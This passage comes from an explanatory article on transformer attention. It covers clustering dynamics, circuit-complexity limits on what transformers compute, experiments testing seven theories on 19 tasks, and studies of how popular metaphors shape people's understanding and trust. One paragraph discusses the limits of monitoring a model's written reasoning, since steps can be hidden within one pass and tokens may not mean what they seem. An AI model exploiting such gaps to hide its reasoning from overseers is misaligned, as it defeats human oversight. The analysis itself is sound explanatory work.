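$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\Big(\sum_j \text{softmax}(\beta\, x_i \cdot x)_j\; x_j\Big)$$

where $P_i$ removes the part of the push that would take the particle off the sphere.

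This heavily simplified transformer has one head, no feed-forward layers and no causal mask, and its query, key and value matrices leave every vector unchanged. Each token therefore moves towards the tokens it already resembles. For two tokens 60° apart and $\beta$ = 1, each token's attention weights are 0.62 for itself and 0.38 for the other. Adding the resulting weighted average to each token's vector and rescaling both vectors to length 1 reduces the angle to about 40°.

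Repeated often enough, this brings all the tokens to one point, which would make them useless for prediction. But Geshkovski and colleagues found that the tokens quickly form several clusters, which then merge very slowly. A network of ordinary depth could stop while the clusters are still distinct. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, Rigollet (2025) analyses these long-lived clusters further and shows that the normalisation method changes how fast tokens draw together.

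As a check, Geshkovski and colleagues ran a Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT, a trained encoder that uses the same weights in every layer. The vectors became steadily more alike over its 24 layers, and more so when they ran it for 48. The check used only one paragraph, and ALBERT is unusually favourable to the theory because most transformers have different weights in each layer. Different matrices can also reverse the result. For example, the tokens push each other apart if the value matrix flips the sign of every vector. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, proved that the kind of arrangement the tokens approach depends on the value matrix.

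### Where the predictions differ

The regression example gives 1.5 under three of these descriptions. A softmax head gives 1.5 because both scores are equal and it averages the answers 2 and 1. Bayesian regression also gives 1.5 if the weights and the noise in the answers each have mean 0 and variance 1. To tell the three apart, an experimenter has to change the prompt:

| Prompt | Softmax smoothing | One gradient step | Bayesian regression |
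|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples, query (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Original examples, query (2, 2) | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| First example repeated ten times, query (1, 1) | 1.91 | 10.5 | 2.32 |

A single softmax head that acts as a smoother averages the answers it has seen, so it cannot predict more than 2. A gradient step of fixed size overshoots by far when an example recurs. In Bayesian regression, the repeats increase the certainty that the first weight is close to 2. However, Von Oswald and colleagues divide the loss by the number of examples, and with a step size of 1 their version of the gradient step gives 1.91 in the last row, the same as the smoother.

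The Hopfield and particle descriptions predict what happens when attention is applied repeatedly. If the keys stay fixed and only the query moves, as in a Hopfield network, the query settles near one key or a group of similar keys, and different queries can settle in different places. If every token moves, as in the particle model, the tokens can all end up together. Neither outcome is obvious from the attention formula, which describes a single step. According to Barbero and colleagues, attention sinks help real models avoid the collapse seen in the particle model.

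## What transformers can and cannot compute

A transformer applies attention a fixed number of times before it produces a token. GPT-2 small, for example, has twelve layers whether the text has ten tokens or a thousand. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process, but the layer processes them in parallel, so the number of sequential steps does not grow.

Suppose a model reads a list of swaps in a row of five cups, such as "swap the first and the third", and must then give the final order. A recurrent network could update the order after each swap, taking 1,000 steps for 1,000 swaps. A twelve-layer transformer that answers immediately has only twelve rounds of attention to combine them all. Some long tasks have a shortcut that takes only a few rounds, and complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, has tools for showing when one exists.

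### Programs that attention can run

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. C-RASP, a later language based on it, has only one operation that moves information between positions, which is counting:

$$C(i) = \#[\,j \le i : B(j)\,]$$

Here $B(j)$ is a yes-or-no property of position *j*, and $C(i)$ is the number of positions up to *i* that have the property. A program that counts the letter "a" takes two lines:

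```
is_a(i)  := token(i) = "a"
count(i) := #[j ≤ i : is_a(j)]
```

If each letter of "banana" is a token, the number of "a"s so far at the six positions is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how a transformer can run a program that uses such counts. A head whose query and key matrices are all zeros gives every visible position the same weight. If the value is 1 at each "a" and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, which is each count divided by the number of letters so far. Two counts at the same position have the same divisor, so the network can compare them without computing the divisor.

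Comparing counts is enough to check whether brackets balance. The program counts opening and closing brackets, looks for positions where the closing brackets are ahead, and counts those positions as errors. For the string "())(" it computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
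| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two bracket counts are equal at the end, but the error shows that a bracket closed before it opened. This check takes two rounds of counting, however long the string is.

A C-RASP program proves that some transformer can solve a problem. To prove that no transformer can, researchers usually compare transformers with circuits.

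### Circuits of constant depth

In complexity theory, a circuit is a network of logic gates, unlike the circuits researchers find in trained models. Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one per length. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates.

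AC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates whose depth is the same for every input length and whose size grows at most polynomially with that length. The "and" and "or" gates can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta add the usual condition that a simple procedure can generate the circuit for each input length.

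Two problems separate these classes: majority, which is deciding whether more than half of the bits in a string are ones, and parity, which is deciding whether the number of ones is odd. For three bits, "and" and "or" gates can compute majority by checking whether any two bits are both ones. For 100 bits, the same method has to check all of the roughly 10²⁹ sets of 51 bits. Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and separately Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that no fixed-depth arrangement of gates avoids this kind of rapid growth, so neither majority nor parity is in AC0.

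Majority and parity are both in TC0. Majority takes a single gate. For parity, a majority gate with some extra inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can test whether at least *k* of the bits are ones. A string has exactly *k* ones if it passes the test for *k* and fails the test for *k* + 1, and its parity is odd if that number is odd. For example, 1011 passes the tests for 1, 2 and 3 and fails the test for 4, so it has three ones and its parity is odd. The circuit runs all the tests at the same time, so its depth doesn't depend on the length of the string.

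### Hard attention, softmax and precision

Theorists often study hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the single position with the highest score. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers of this kind can solve only problems in AC0. The proof builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins these circuits. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the combined circuit is too, and selecting one position takes only "and", "or" and "not" gates. A transformer with hard attention therefore cannot compute majority or parity for inputs of every length, and this result does not rely on any unproved assumption.

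A softmax head averages values from up to *n* positions, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. Adding *n* numbers in constant depth requires majority gates, so the same construction gives a circuit in TC0, provided the model stores each number using a number of bits proportional to log *n*. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20.

What a transformer can compute depends heavily on the precision assumed. With a fixed number of bits, a head cannot spread its weight evenly over a long enough text. If weights must be multiples of 1/1,024, for example, a weight of 1/5,000 rounds to zero. Softmax transformers with fixed precision are limited to AC0. Arbitrary precision could make them more powerful, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that researchers widely consider it unrealistic.

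The theorems also assume a fixed number of layers and heads and texts of unlimited length. The survey's formal model leaves out normalisation, which can change the results drastically depending on its definition. The bounds are for encoders, but they also cover decoders that write no intermediate tokens, because those decoders are weaker than encoders. They don't directly cover designs such as Qwen3-Next, which mixes attention with DeltaNet layers.

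A real model accepts texts only up to a maximum length, and for any fixed length a large enough network could in principle store every answer in a table. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't determine whether a particular model will solve a particular 50-bit parity problem.

TC0 is also only an upper bound on what transformers can compute. Transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the size of their vectors can grow as a power of the text's length, but researchers conjecture that transformers with fixed-size vectors cannot.

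### Are there problems beyond TC0?

Merging neighbouring pairs turns 1,000 cup swaps into 500 rearrangements, then 250, and so on, leaving a single rearrangement after ten rounds. A million swaps take 20 rounds. A twelve-layer transformer might therefore handle 1,000 swaps but fail on a million. The class NC1, which contains TC0, consists of the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a number of rounds proportional to log *n*. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, so a constant-depth shortcut for the cups would give one for every problem in the class.

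If TC0 and NC1 are different classes, no softmax transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve the cup problem at every length in one pass. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey and Altabaa and colleagues' October paper treat the limits beyond TC0 as unproved.

AI systems settled many related questions that autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October. One proves that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but none separates TC0 from NC1. Another improves a four-decade-old limit on depth-three circuits, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). Those circuits have no majority gates, so the result doesn't settle what TC0 can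 do.

In November, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Whether TC0 equals NC1 still appeared to be an open question in early December 2026.

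### How intermediate tokens add power

The limits above apply to a model that answers in one pass. When a model writes intermediate tokens, each new pass can use the results of earlier ones, so the number of sequential steps grows with the number of tokens. To find the parity of 1011, a model can write the parity so far after each bit, giving 1, 1, 0, 1. A shallow network can compute each new token because it depends only on the last token written and one bit of the input. For the cups, the model can write the order after every swap.

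How much this helps depends on how many tokens the model may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main theorems, for an input of length *n*:

| Intermediate tokens | Attention | Precision | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log *n* | softmax | fixed | nothing outside AC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | softmax | log *n* | nothing outside TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | average-hard | log *n* | everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
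| Any fixed power of *n* | average-hard | log *n* | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | softmax | log *n* | anything a Turing machine can compute |

Average-hard attention is an idealisation that divides the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. Softmax attention can imitate most kinds of hard attention with suitable position encodings, but the exact result for polynomial time was proved for average-hard attention.

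Writing a small number of tokens adds little to what a transformer can compute, because there are few texts it could write. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the model writes log₂ *n* tokens for an input of length *n*. If *n* is 1,024, the model writes 10 tokens, so there are only 1,024 possible sequences. A circuit can check all of them at once to find the one the model would produce, and its depth does not have to grow with *n*. If the model writes 1,024 tokens instead, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sequences, which is too many to check this way.

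A problem can be solved in polynomial time if some program solves every input of length *n* in a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of *n*. Sorting a list and finding the shortest route on a map are two such problems. A transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve only problems of this kind, because an ordinary computer can carry out each pass in polynomial time.

Theorists show that a transformer can compute as much as a Turing machine by making it imitate one. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at each step. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol in the current cell from these tokens. It adds up the moves to find the machine's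 position, looks for the most recent step at which the machine was in that cell, and retrieves the symbol written then.

Suppose a Turing machine writes 1 and moves right, then writes 0 and moves left. The moves sum to zero, so the machine is back at its starting cell, and the last token written at that cell records a 1. A transformer can compute the sum as an average by attending equally to all the moves, then find that token by its content, much as an induction head does.

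### Seven theories and 19 tasks

All these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Altabaa and colleagues therefore turned seven theories of transformers into predictions about which of 19 tasks are easy, and tested the predictions on trained models. The tasks included majority, parity, looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and finding paths in a graph.

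The first experiment trained four-layer transformers on inputs of one size and tested them on new inputs of the same size, up to 256. Each task had training sets of up to 65,536 examples and five runs per set-up. The second experiment trained models on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It covered 27 combinations of model size and position encoding, because earlier work had shown that the encoding strongly affects how well a model handles longer inputs.

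The third experiment tested five pretrained models on the tasks with reasoning disabled: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples. Input sizes went up to 128.

In each experiment, a task counted as easy if at least one model reached 90% at the largest size. In the second experiment, that model also had to reach 90% at every smaller size. Scores are scaled so that, for most tasks, always giving the most common answer scores zero. The table gives the number of correct predictions for each of the seven theories, and the last row gives the number for a baseline that calls every task hard.

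| Theory | What it compares a transformer with | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | programs that count | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | hard attention with a causal mask | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | circuits without majority gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | a channel that carries limited information from the start of a text to the end | 12 | 8 | 8 |
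| TC0 | circuits with majority gates | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | many computers that exchange limited messages in rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | a learner that struggles when changing one bit often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | – | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Of the seven theories, C-RASP made the most correct predictions in every experiment. But for the pretrained models, which solved only two of the 17 tasks, predicting that every task was hard would have been more accurate than any of the theories. The small models' scores are better evidence for C-RASP, because those models solved eight tasks in the first experiment and six in the second.

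The table is a somewhat unfair test of TC0 because Altabaa and colleagues counted every problem in TC0 as predicted to be easy, while the theorem implies only that a transformer cannot solve problems outside TC0. Only two tasks were predicted to be hard, finding directed and undirected paths in a graph, and all the models failed at both in all three experiments.

The majority task is the clearest evidence against theories that assume hard attention. The star-free, AC0 and BAPO accounts all predicted it would be hard, but small transformers learned it and still solved it on inputs eight times as long as those in training.

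#### What C-RASP gets wrong

Induction is the most informative case where C-RASP fails to match what transformers learn. In the string B C A B A, one step of induction from the last A gives the B that followed the previous A. Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do this for strings of every length, because C-RASP can count matching positions but cannot choose where to attend based on the current token. The small transformers learned it anyway, and 5 of the 27 combinations also solved it on longer inputs.

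Even where C-RASP can perform a lookup, it may need a very large program. For one family of lookup tasks with keys of *m* bits, Altabaa and colleagues proved that a C-RASP program needs size at least proportional to $2^m/m$, while a single softmax head needs vectors of length proportional to *m*. For 20-bit keys, ignoring constant factors, this means a program size of at least roughly 52,000, compared with a vector length of 20.

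A second step of induction continues from the B, finds the B at the start of the string and returns C. The small transformers solved two-step induction only on strings of eight symbols and never solved three-step induction. C-RASP predicted that both tasks would be hard, but it predicted the same for the one-step task, so these correct predictions explain little about why chaining lookups is difficult. Star-free, AC0, TC0, MPC and BAPO all predicted that the two- and three-step tasks would be easy.

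The bracket-matching results support C-RASP more convincingly. The theory predicts that a transformer can match one type of bracket at any depth of nesting, using a program like the one above. One of the 135 training runs in the second experiment produced a model that did so up to the largest size tested. That model had no position encoding, only a marker at the start of the text, which is close to what C-RASP assumes. Other tasks needed different encodings. For instance, only relative encodings worked for one-step induction. None of the theories explains which encoding will suit which task.

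### What can be expressed and what is learned

Three of the theories correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but their reason was that a transformer cannot express it, and the experiments point to a different cause. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a training set of 65,536 examples contains each one about 256 times. The five networks trained on such sets still got just 49.7% to 59.1% of the training examples right, and guessing would get 50%.

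A four-layer transformer can represent the parity of eight bits. One head with equal weights can find the fraction of ones, and the feed-forward layer only has to tell nine possible values apart. For strings of any length, Barceló and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers with average-hard attention and a mask can compute parity. The search for the right weights failed here, even though a solution exists.

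Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity theory, which Hahn and Rofin proposed in 2024, comes closest to explaining why. Flipping any single bit of a string changes its parity, so all 256 possible flips of a 256-bit string reverse the answer. For majority, a single flip matters only when the count is close to half, and on a random 256-bit string an average of about 13 of the 256 possible flips would each reverse the answer. Hahn and Rofin proved that when a function is as sensitive to its input as parity is, a transformer that computes it is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. Good solutions are then isolated among bad ones, so gradient descent is unlikely to find them.

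The comparison with sparse parity fits this account. In that task, only two or three fixed positions affect the answer, so at most three single-position changes can reverse it. The networks learned the task, although at sizes of 64 and above no more than one run in 25 succeeded.

Training also caused other failures. In one task, a network had to determine whether a list of connections contained a particular one. It failed when the training data gave only the final answer. When the researchers put the question before the list and labelled every connection as a match or not, networks solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the extra labels may not account for all of the improvement, but the result shows that a small transformer can represent the solution. In binary addition, accuracy rose with more data and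 varied widely between runs, which also suggests that the networks had trouble learning the task.

These results don't prove that parity is unlearnable. All the runs in the first experiment used the same learning rate and lasted 2,048 training steps, and a different procedure might succeed.

### Pretrained models with and without reasoning

The pretrained models did worse than the small ones on several tasks. Without reasoning, they reliably checked whether all the bits in a string were ones and whether a graph contained a given connection. They succeeded at majority and at looking up a symbol by its position only with short inputs, although four-layer transformers had learned both tasks at size 256. Architectural limits cannot explain this difference. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenisation, training data and learning many tasks at once may have caused it.

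The pretrained models also failed at one-step induction, which is surprising because researchers have found induction heads in language models. The test strings used only four letters, so in the longest strings each letter occurred about 32 times, and only its most recent earlier occurrence determined the answer. Induction heads may be less useful for this task than for continuing a rare name or phrase.

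Altabaa and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the same prompts with a medium amount of reasoning. It solved most versions of the tasks up to size 128, including parity, majority and finding paths in a graph. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and checking whether the bits at three given positions were all ones.

Some of these exceptions probably result from how the models were tested. In the bracket task, the model had to list every token that could legally follow each part of the string, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. In binary addition, the model ran out of tokens on between 3% and 25% of the answers, depending on the format, and these counted as errors. Excluding them would have raised accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at some sizes but would not have changed any task's grade.

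We would expect this improvement from the theorems about intermediate tokens. But GPT-5 was trained to reason and may use the extra tokens for other things, such as checking its work, so the comparison is not a clean test of the theorems. It also covers only one model, from August 2025.

### Systems that write long reasoning and use tools

A deployed system that writes thousands of tokens before answering is not bound by the limits on a single pass. With enough tokens, according to the theorems, it can solve any problem that is solvable in polynomial time, whether or not TC0 differs from NC1. Tools also remove the limits. To count the ones in a string, for example, a transformer only has to write a short program and read the result after a computer runs it.

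Transformers face other limits in practice. The constructions assume that the model gets every step right. If each step has a 0.999 probability of being correct, and errors are independent and never corrected, a 1,000-step calculation comes out right only 37% of the time. The context window also limits how many steps the model can keep available. Each step takes time and costs money, so a problem that is solvable in polynomial time can still need far too many tokens to be practical.

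The single-pass limits still apply when a model writes nothing down. Within one pass, information can go through no more layers than the model has, so a longer chain of dependent steps has to continue through the tokens the model writes or through a tool. People who monitor a model's reasoning therefore have a reason to read those tokens. They may still miss important steps, because a shortcut may fit the computation into one pass, as the circuit for parity does, and the theorems hold even if the tokens do not mean what they appear to mean.

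## Explanations for non-specialists and what people take from them

The terms "query", "key" and "head" confuse even people who are comfortable with mathematics. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026) begins with a complaint from someone who had worked for decades on nonlinear systems, statistics and linguistics and still found the jargon baffling, since linguists do not speak of "keys". Popular explanations have to overcome the same confusion in readers with far less preparation. The best known include an illustrated article, a video, an essay without equations and an interactive tool.

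### How popular explanations introduce attention

*The Illustrated Transformer* (Alammar, 2018) works through the attention calculation in six steps, with pictures of the vectors and matrices. It describes queries, keys and values only as "abstractions that are useful for calculating and thinking about attention", so readers learn what a query is by following what the network does with it.

Alammar's article uses the example "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". When the model processes "it", one attention head puts most of its weight on "the animal" and another on "tired". This picture is partly wrong for a chatbot, because it shows the encoder of the 2017 translation model, where every position can draw on the whole sentence. A chatbot typically uses a decoder, where the mask keeps "it" from drawing on "tired", so the network can connect the two words only at "tired"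 or later.

Alammar also writes that a word will "clearly" give the most weight to itself. The attention formula doesn't guarantee this, and previous-token heads give the most weight to the preceding token instead.

Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, the text version of a video from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, begin by imagining what one attention head might do. In "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest", each noun's query represents the question of whether there are any adjectives in front of it. The keys of "fluffy" and "blue" match the query of "creature", so the head adds their values to the vector for "creature", which then represents a fluffy blue creature.

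They then give the full calculation, including the mask, and count the parameters. Each attention head in GPT-3 has four matrices, with 1,572,864 parameters in each. There are 96 heads in each of 96 layers, so attention accounts for just under 58 billion parameters, about a third of the model.

Sanderson and Sun warn more than once that the adjective example is made up and that the behaviour of real heads is much harder to work out. Readers who move on to technical papers will find some conventions reversed. The video's grid of scores has a column for each query instead of a row. The video also describes "fluffy" as attending to "creature", while researchers normally say that the position with the query attends to the position with the key.

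Lee and Trott (2023), in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, compare attention to a matchmaking service for words. In this analogy, each word makes a checklist of what it is looking for, the query, and another of its own characteristics, the key. In "John wants his bank to cash the", the query for "his" might describe a noun for a male person, which the key for "John" matches. The network then moves information from "John" to "his". This account doesn't include a separate value vector or attention weights, so a reader could think that a head finds one match and ignores all the other words.

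The essay partly makes up for this with a real example. Researchers at Redwood Research studied how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found two heads that marked the second "John" as a repeat. Four others used that mark to stop three more from copying "John", so those three copied "Mary" instead. The matchmaking analogy would not lead readers to expect heads that prevent a match. Lee and Trott add that even these nine heads do not explain why the model predicted a name at all.

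Cho and colleagues' Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 small in a web browser. Users type their own text and watch the vectors move through the network, with queries in blue, keys in red and scores in purple. They can open each step, down to single entries of a matrix. Because the numbers come from a working model, the tool can show how an attention head works without inventing a purpose for it. But users can't tell from the arithmetic what a head is for, or whether heads specialise or work together, which one user wanted to know.

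### Testing the comparisons

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, accepts metaphors as aids to intuition but cautions against arguing that AI will cause something because it is just like something else. One way to test a comparison is to ask what someone who knew only that comparison would predict.

#### A search through a library

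*Some Intuition on Attention and the Transformer* compares attention to taking a question to a library. The question is the query, the book titles are the keys, and the contents are the values. The comparison correctly treats what a head matches and what it returns as separate, and induction heads depend on that separation.

An attention head searches only the text the model is processing, using keys and values that the network computes from that text. The library analogy suggests instead that the model searches its training documents, because a library exists before anyone visits it. Whatever the model retains from training is in its weights. A head also always returns a blend of values, whereas a library visitor can leave with one book or none.

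#### A spotlight

The word "attention" suggests a spotlight, and Alammar writes of how much "focus" to place on each word. The comparison correctly conveys that giving one token more weight leaves less for the others, but it also suggests a single beam, whereas a transformer has many attention heads.

Because of attention sinks, heads often put much of their attention weight on the first token, even though it contributes very little to their outputs. The spotlight metaphor is therefore also misleading when it suggests that the tokens with the most weight matter most.

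#### Words talking to each other

The video and the essay both describe words as asking questions or looking around for one another. Lee and Trott note that the network does this, not the words, and say they chose the phrasing to stress that transformers process text word by word. This phrasing correctly conveys that information moves between positions and that what moves depends on the text.

In a conversation, though, people fit their answers to the question, whereas a head computes the key and value at "John" without using any query. Every later position that attends to "John" therefore receives the same value, with a different weight. This causes errors such as "keep … in bay", described earlier.

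A decoder passes information only forward, from earlier words to later ones, while a conversation goes both ways. In "The bank was muddy", the vectors at "bank" are the same as they would be in "The bank was closed", so the network can settle which kind of bank it is only at the last word or later. A person who pictures the words in discussion would expect "muddy" to change the vectors at "bank".

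#### A blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. A house plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The machine had compressed the image and lost the difference between the labels, yet the copy still looked sharp. Chiang suggests that a chatbot's made-up facts are errors of the same kind. He writes that the blurriness "doesn't make the picture as a whole look less sharp" (quoted in NextDraft's *Blurred Speech*).

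The sizes of Llama 3.1 405B and its training text support the comparison between language models and lossy compression. The model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 60 terabytes of text at about four characters per token. Its parameters take up about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each, so they cannot hold all of that text word for word. The comparison also explains why false answers are as fluent as true ones.

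The comparison of a model to a blurry copy of its training text misleads people when they apply it to text in the prompt, because it implies that the model could only roughly reproduce a contract pasted there. Attention has direct access to the prompt, and induction heads can copy from it, so a model is usually much better at quoting a document it has been given than one from its training data. The comparison also leaves out the procedures a model uses, such as those Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add numbers.

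#### Temperature as creativity

Raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied, which is usually what people want from a "creativity" setting, but that name wrongly suggests that it also improves ideas. In the earlier example of "The soup is", raising the temperature from 1 to 2 doubled the probability of "purple". It would have done the same for any other word with that score, whether inspired or absurd. A model can also produce something new at a low temperature, despite what the name suggests, because the most likely continuation of an unusual prompt can be a text that nobody has written before.

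Cho and colleagues designed their tool partly to correct this comparison by letting users adjust the temperature and watch the probabilities change. One participant found this the most helpful part and described it as seeing "how much creativity I want it to have".

#### Comparisons for the whole system

In her column *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) discusses metaphors for language models as a whole. One comes from the neural network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote that it was as if an alien had appeared and could communicate in an eerily human way. Mitchell takes the variety of metaphors as a sign of how deeply experts disagree about what these systems are. Her discussion on the podcast Many Minds (2026) also covered comparisons to parrots, role players and crowds.

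A metaphor can also shape research. In Mitchell's example, summarised in IGC Publishing's *the language of ai* (2025), people who think of a model as a mind give it IQ and personality tests. These tests were designed for people and rely on assumptions that may not hold for a model. For instance, an IQ score means little if the test-taker has already seen the answers, and a model's training text may have included them.

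### Do people learn more from a tool, an article or a video?

Cho and colleagues tested their tool on 90 people who said they knew little or nothing about how generative AI works but wanted to learn. Each person spent up to 45 minutes studying either the tool, an article by Alammar about GPT-2, or a 3Blue1Brown video. The researchers cut material that was not about text models, then gave everyone the same closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. One question was about what queries, keys and values do, and another was about how temperature affects the text.

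Tool users answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven, which was better than both the article readers and the video viewers (p = 0.021 for each comparison). Their lead over article readers was clearest on output probabilities, and their lead over video viewers was clearest on the overall architecture. On attention, the difference from either group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

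Video viewers rated their own understanding about as highly as tool users did, but scored as low on the quiz as article readers. One viewer who rated their understanding 4 out of 5 admitted to not remembering the details during the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding, while a tool lets people find out what they have not understood. With about 30 people in each group, the similarity in ratings is only a rough finding, but the mismatch with the quiz scores is a good reason not to judge an explanation by how clear it felt.

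The tool's advantage is uncertain for several reasons. The researchers were testing their own product, and two of the three instructors who helped choose the learning goals and review the questions also co-wrote the paper. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an advantage for the tool. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.04 for the main result and 0.11 for attention, so the main result would remain statistically significant but the evidence on attention would be weak.

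The researchers also excluded 38 of the 128 participants, mostly to remove those who had not engaged with the material. One check was a set of questions about the particular article, video or tool each group had studied, so it may have been harder to pass in one group than in another. If so, the remaining groups could differ in diligence as well as in what they had studied.

The study also does not show that interaction was what helped. The tool included a 20-step written guide, which users rated as its most useful feature, and a video with the same guide might have worked as well. The quiz came straight after the session and left out the mathematics, so it gives little evidence of what people would remember a month later or whether they could follow a calculation.

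### Machines, tools and companions

An explanation can also affect what people believe a model is. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) argues that the choice of metaphor affects whether people trust AI too much or use it too little. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues tested the effect on people's beliefs with three short videos loosely based on Dennett's three stances.

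The machine video explained next-word prediction, attention and sampling. The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing prompts. The companion video described language models as social beings and told viewers that talking to one is like talking to a close friend who truly cares about them. All three were under five minutes long and had the same narrator and the same section on training data.

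In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched either one of the videos or no video. They then rated language models on 40 capacities, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups based on how people's ratings correlated.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups | Difference |
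|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

The companion video raised the average rating by about a third of a point. Chen and colleagues don't give a standardised effect size, but their confidence intervals imply that individual averages had a standard deviation of about 0.8. By that estimate, the effect was a little over 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderate for a video of less than five minutes.

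Some of the effect may be simple repetition. Viewers were instructed to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned in the video, and the companion video said that language models show empathy and understanding. But the effect remained when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities that the video mentioned, so viewers were also drawing their own conclusions. Even after hearing that the model truly cares, they gave emotional capacities an average rating of only 2.15 out of 7.

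People who saw the machine video did not give lower ratings than people who saw no video. Ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall, unlike those of emotional and physiological capacities, which were already near the minimum. The script may be part of the reason, because it describes attention as helping the model "pay attention" to clues and calls the first stage of prediction "context understanding". The experiment therefore does not show how a stricter account of the mechanism would affect the ratings.

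Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 versus 4.47 out of 7), although the average ratings hardly changed. Video viewers in the Transformer Explainer study felt more confident too, but this doesn't mean that either group was better informed. The machine and tool videos also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

#### Does the description change how people use a model?

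In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task. People answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two options, after reading a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with a statement that contradicted them. For example, one response began with the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal but later included the statement that diving there is completely banned.

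The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but it had no clear effect on how much they relied on Theta. Participants in all four groups chose Theta's answer between 74% and 77% of the time, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

Contradictions affected agreement much more than the videos did. Across all participants, agreement with Theta fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for inconsistent ones. Among people who had seen the machine video, it fell from 87% to 57%. A contradiction cut the odds of agreement by 65% in the group without a video and by 81% in the group that saw the machine video (p = 0.004 for the difference).

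Chen and colleagues suggest that describing models as machines may help people stay alert to unreliable answers. The result fits that idea, but more suspicion did not necessarily mean better answers. Half of the inconsistent responses gave the right answer, so rejecting them all would have been no more accurate than accepting them all. People were also bad at spotting errors without a contradiction, and agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). The machine video seems to have made people react more strongly to visible contradictions, which helps only when an error produces one.

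#### Attributed minds and trust

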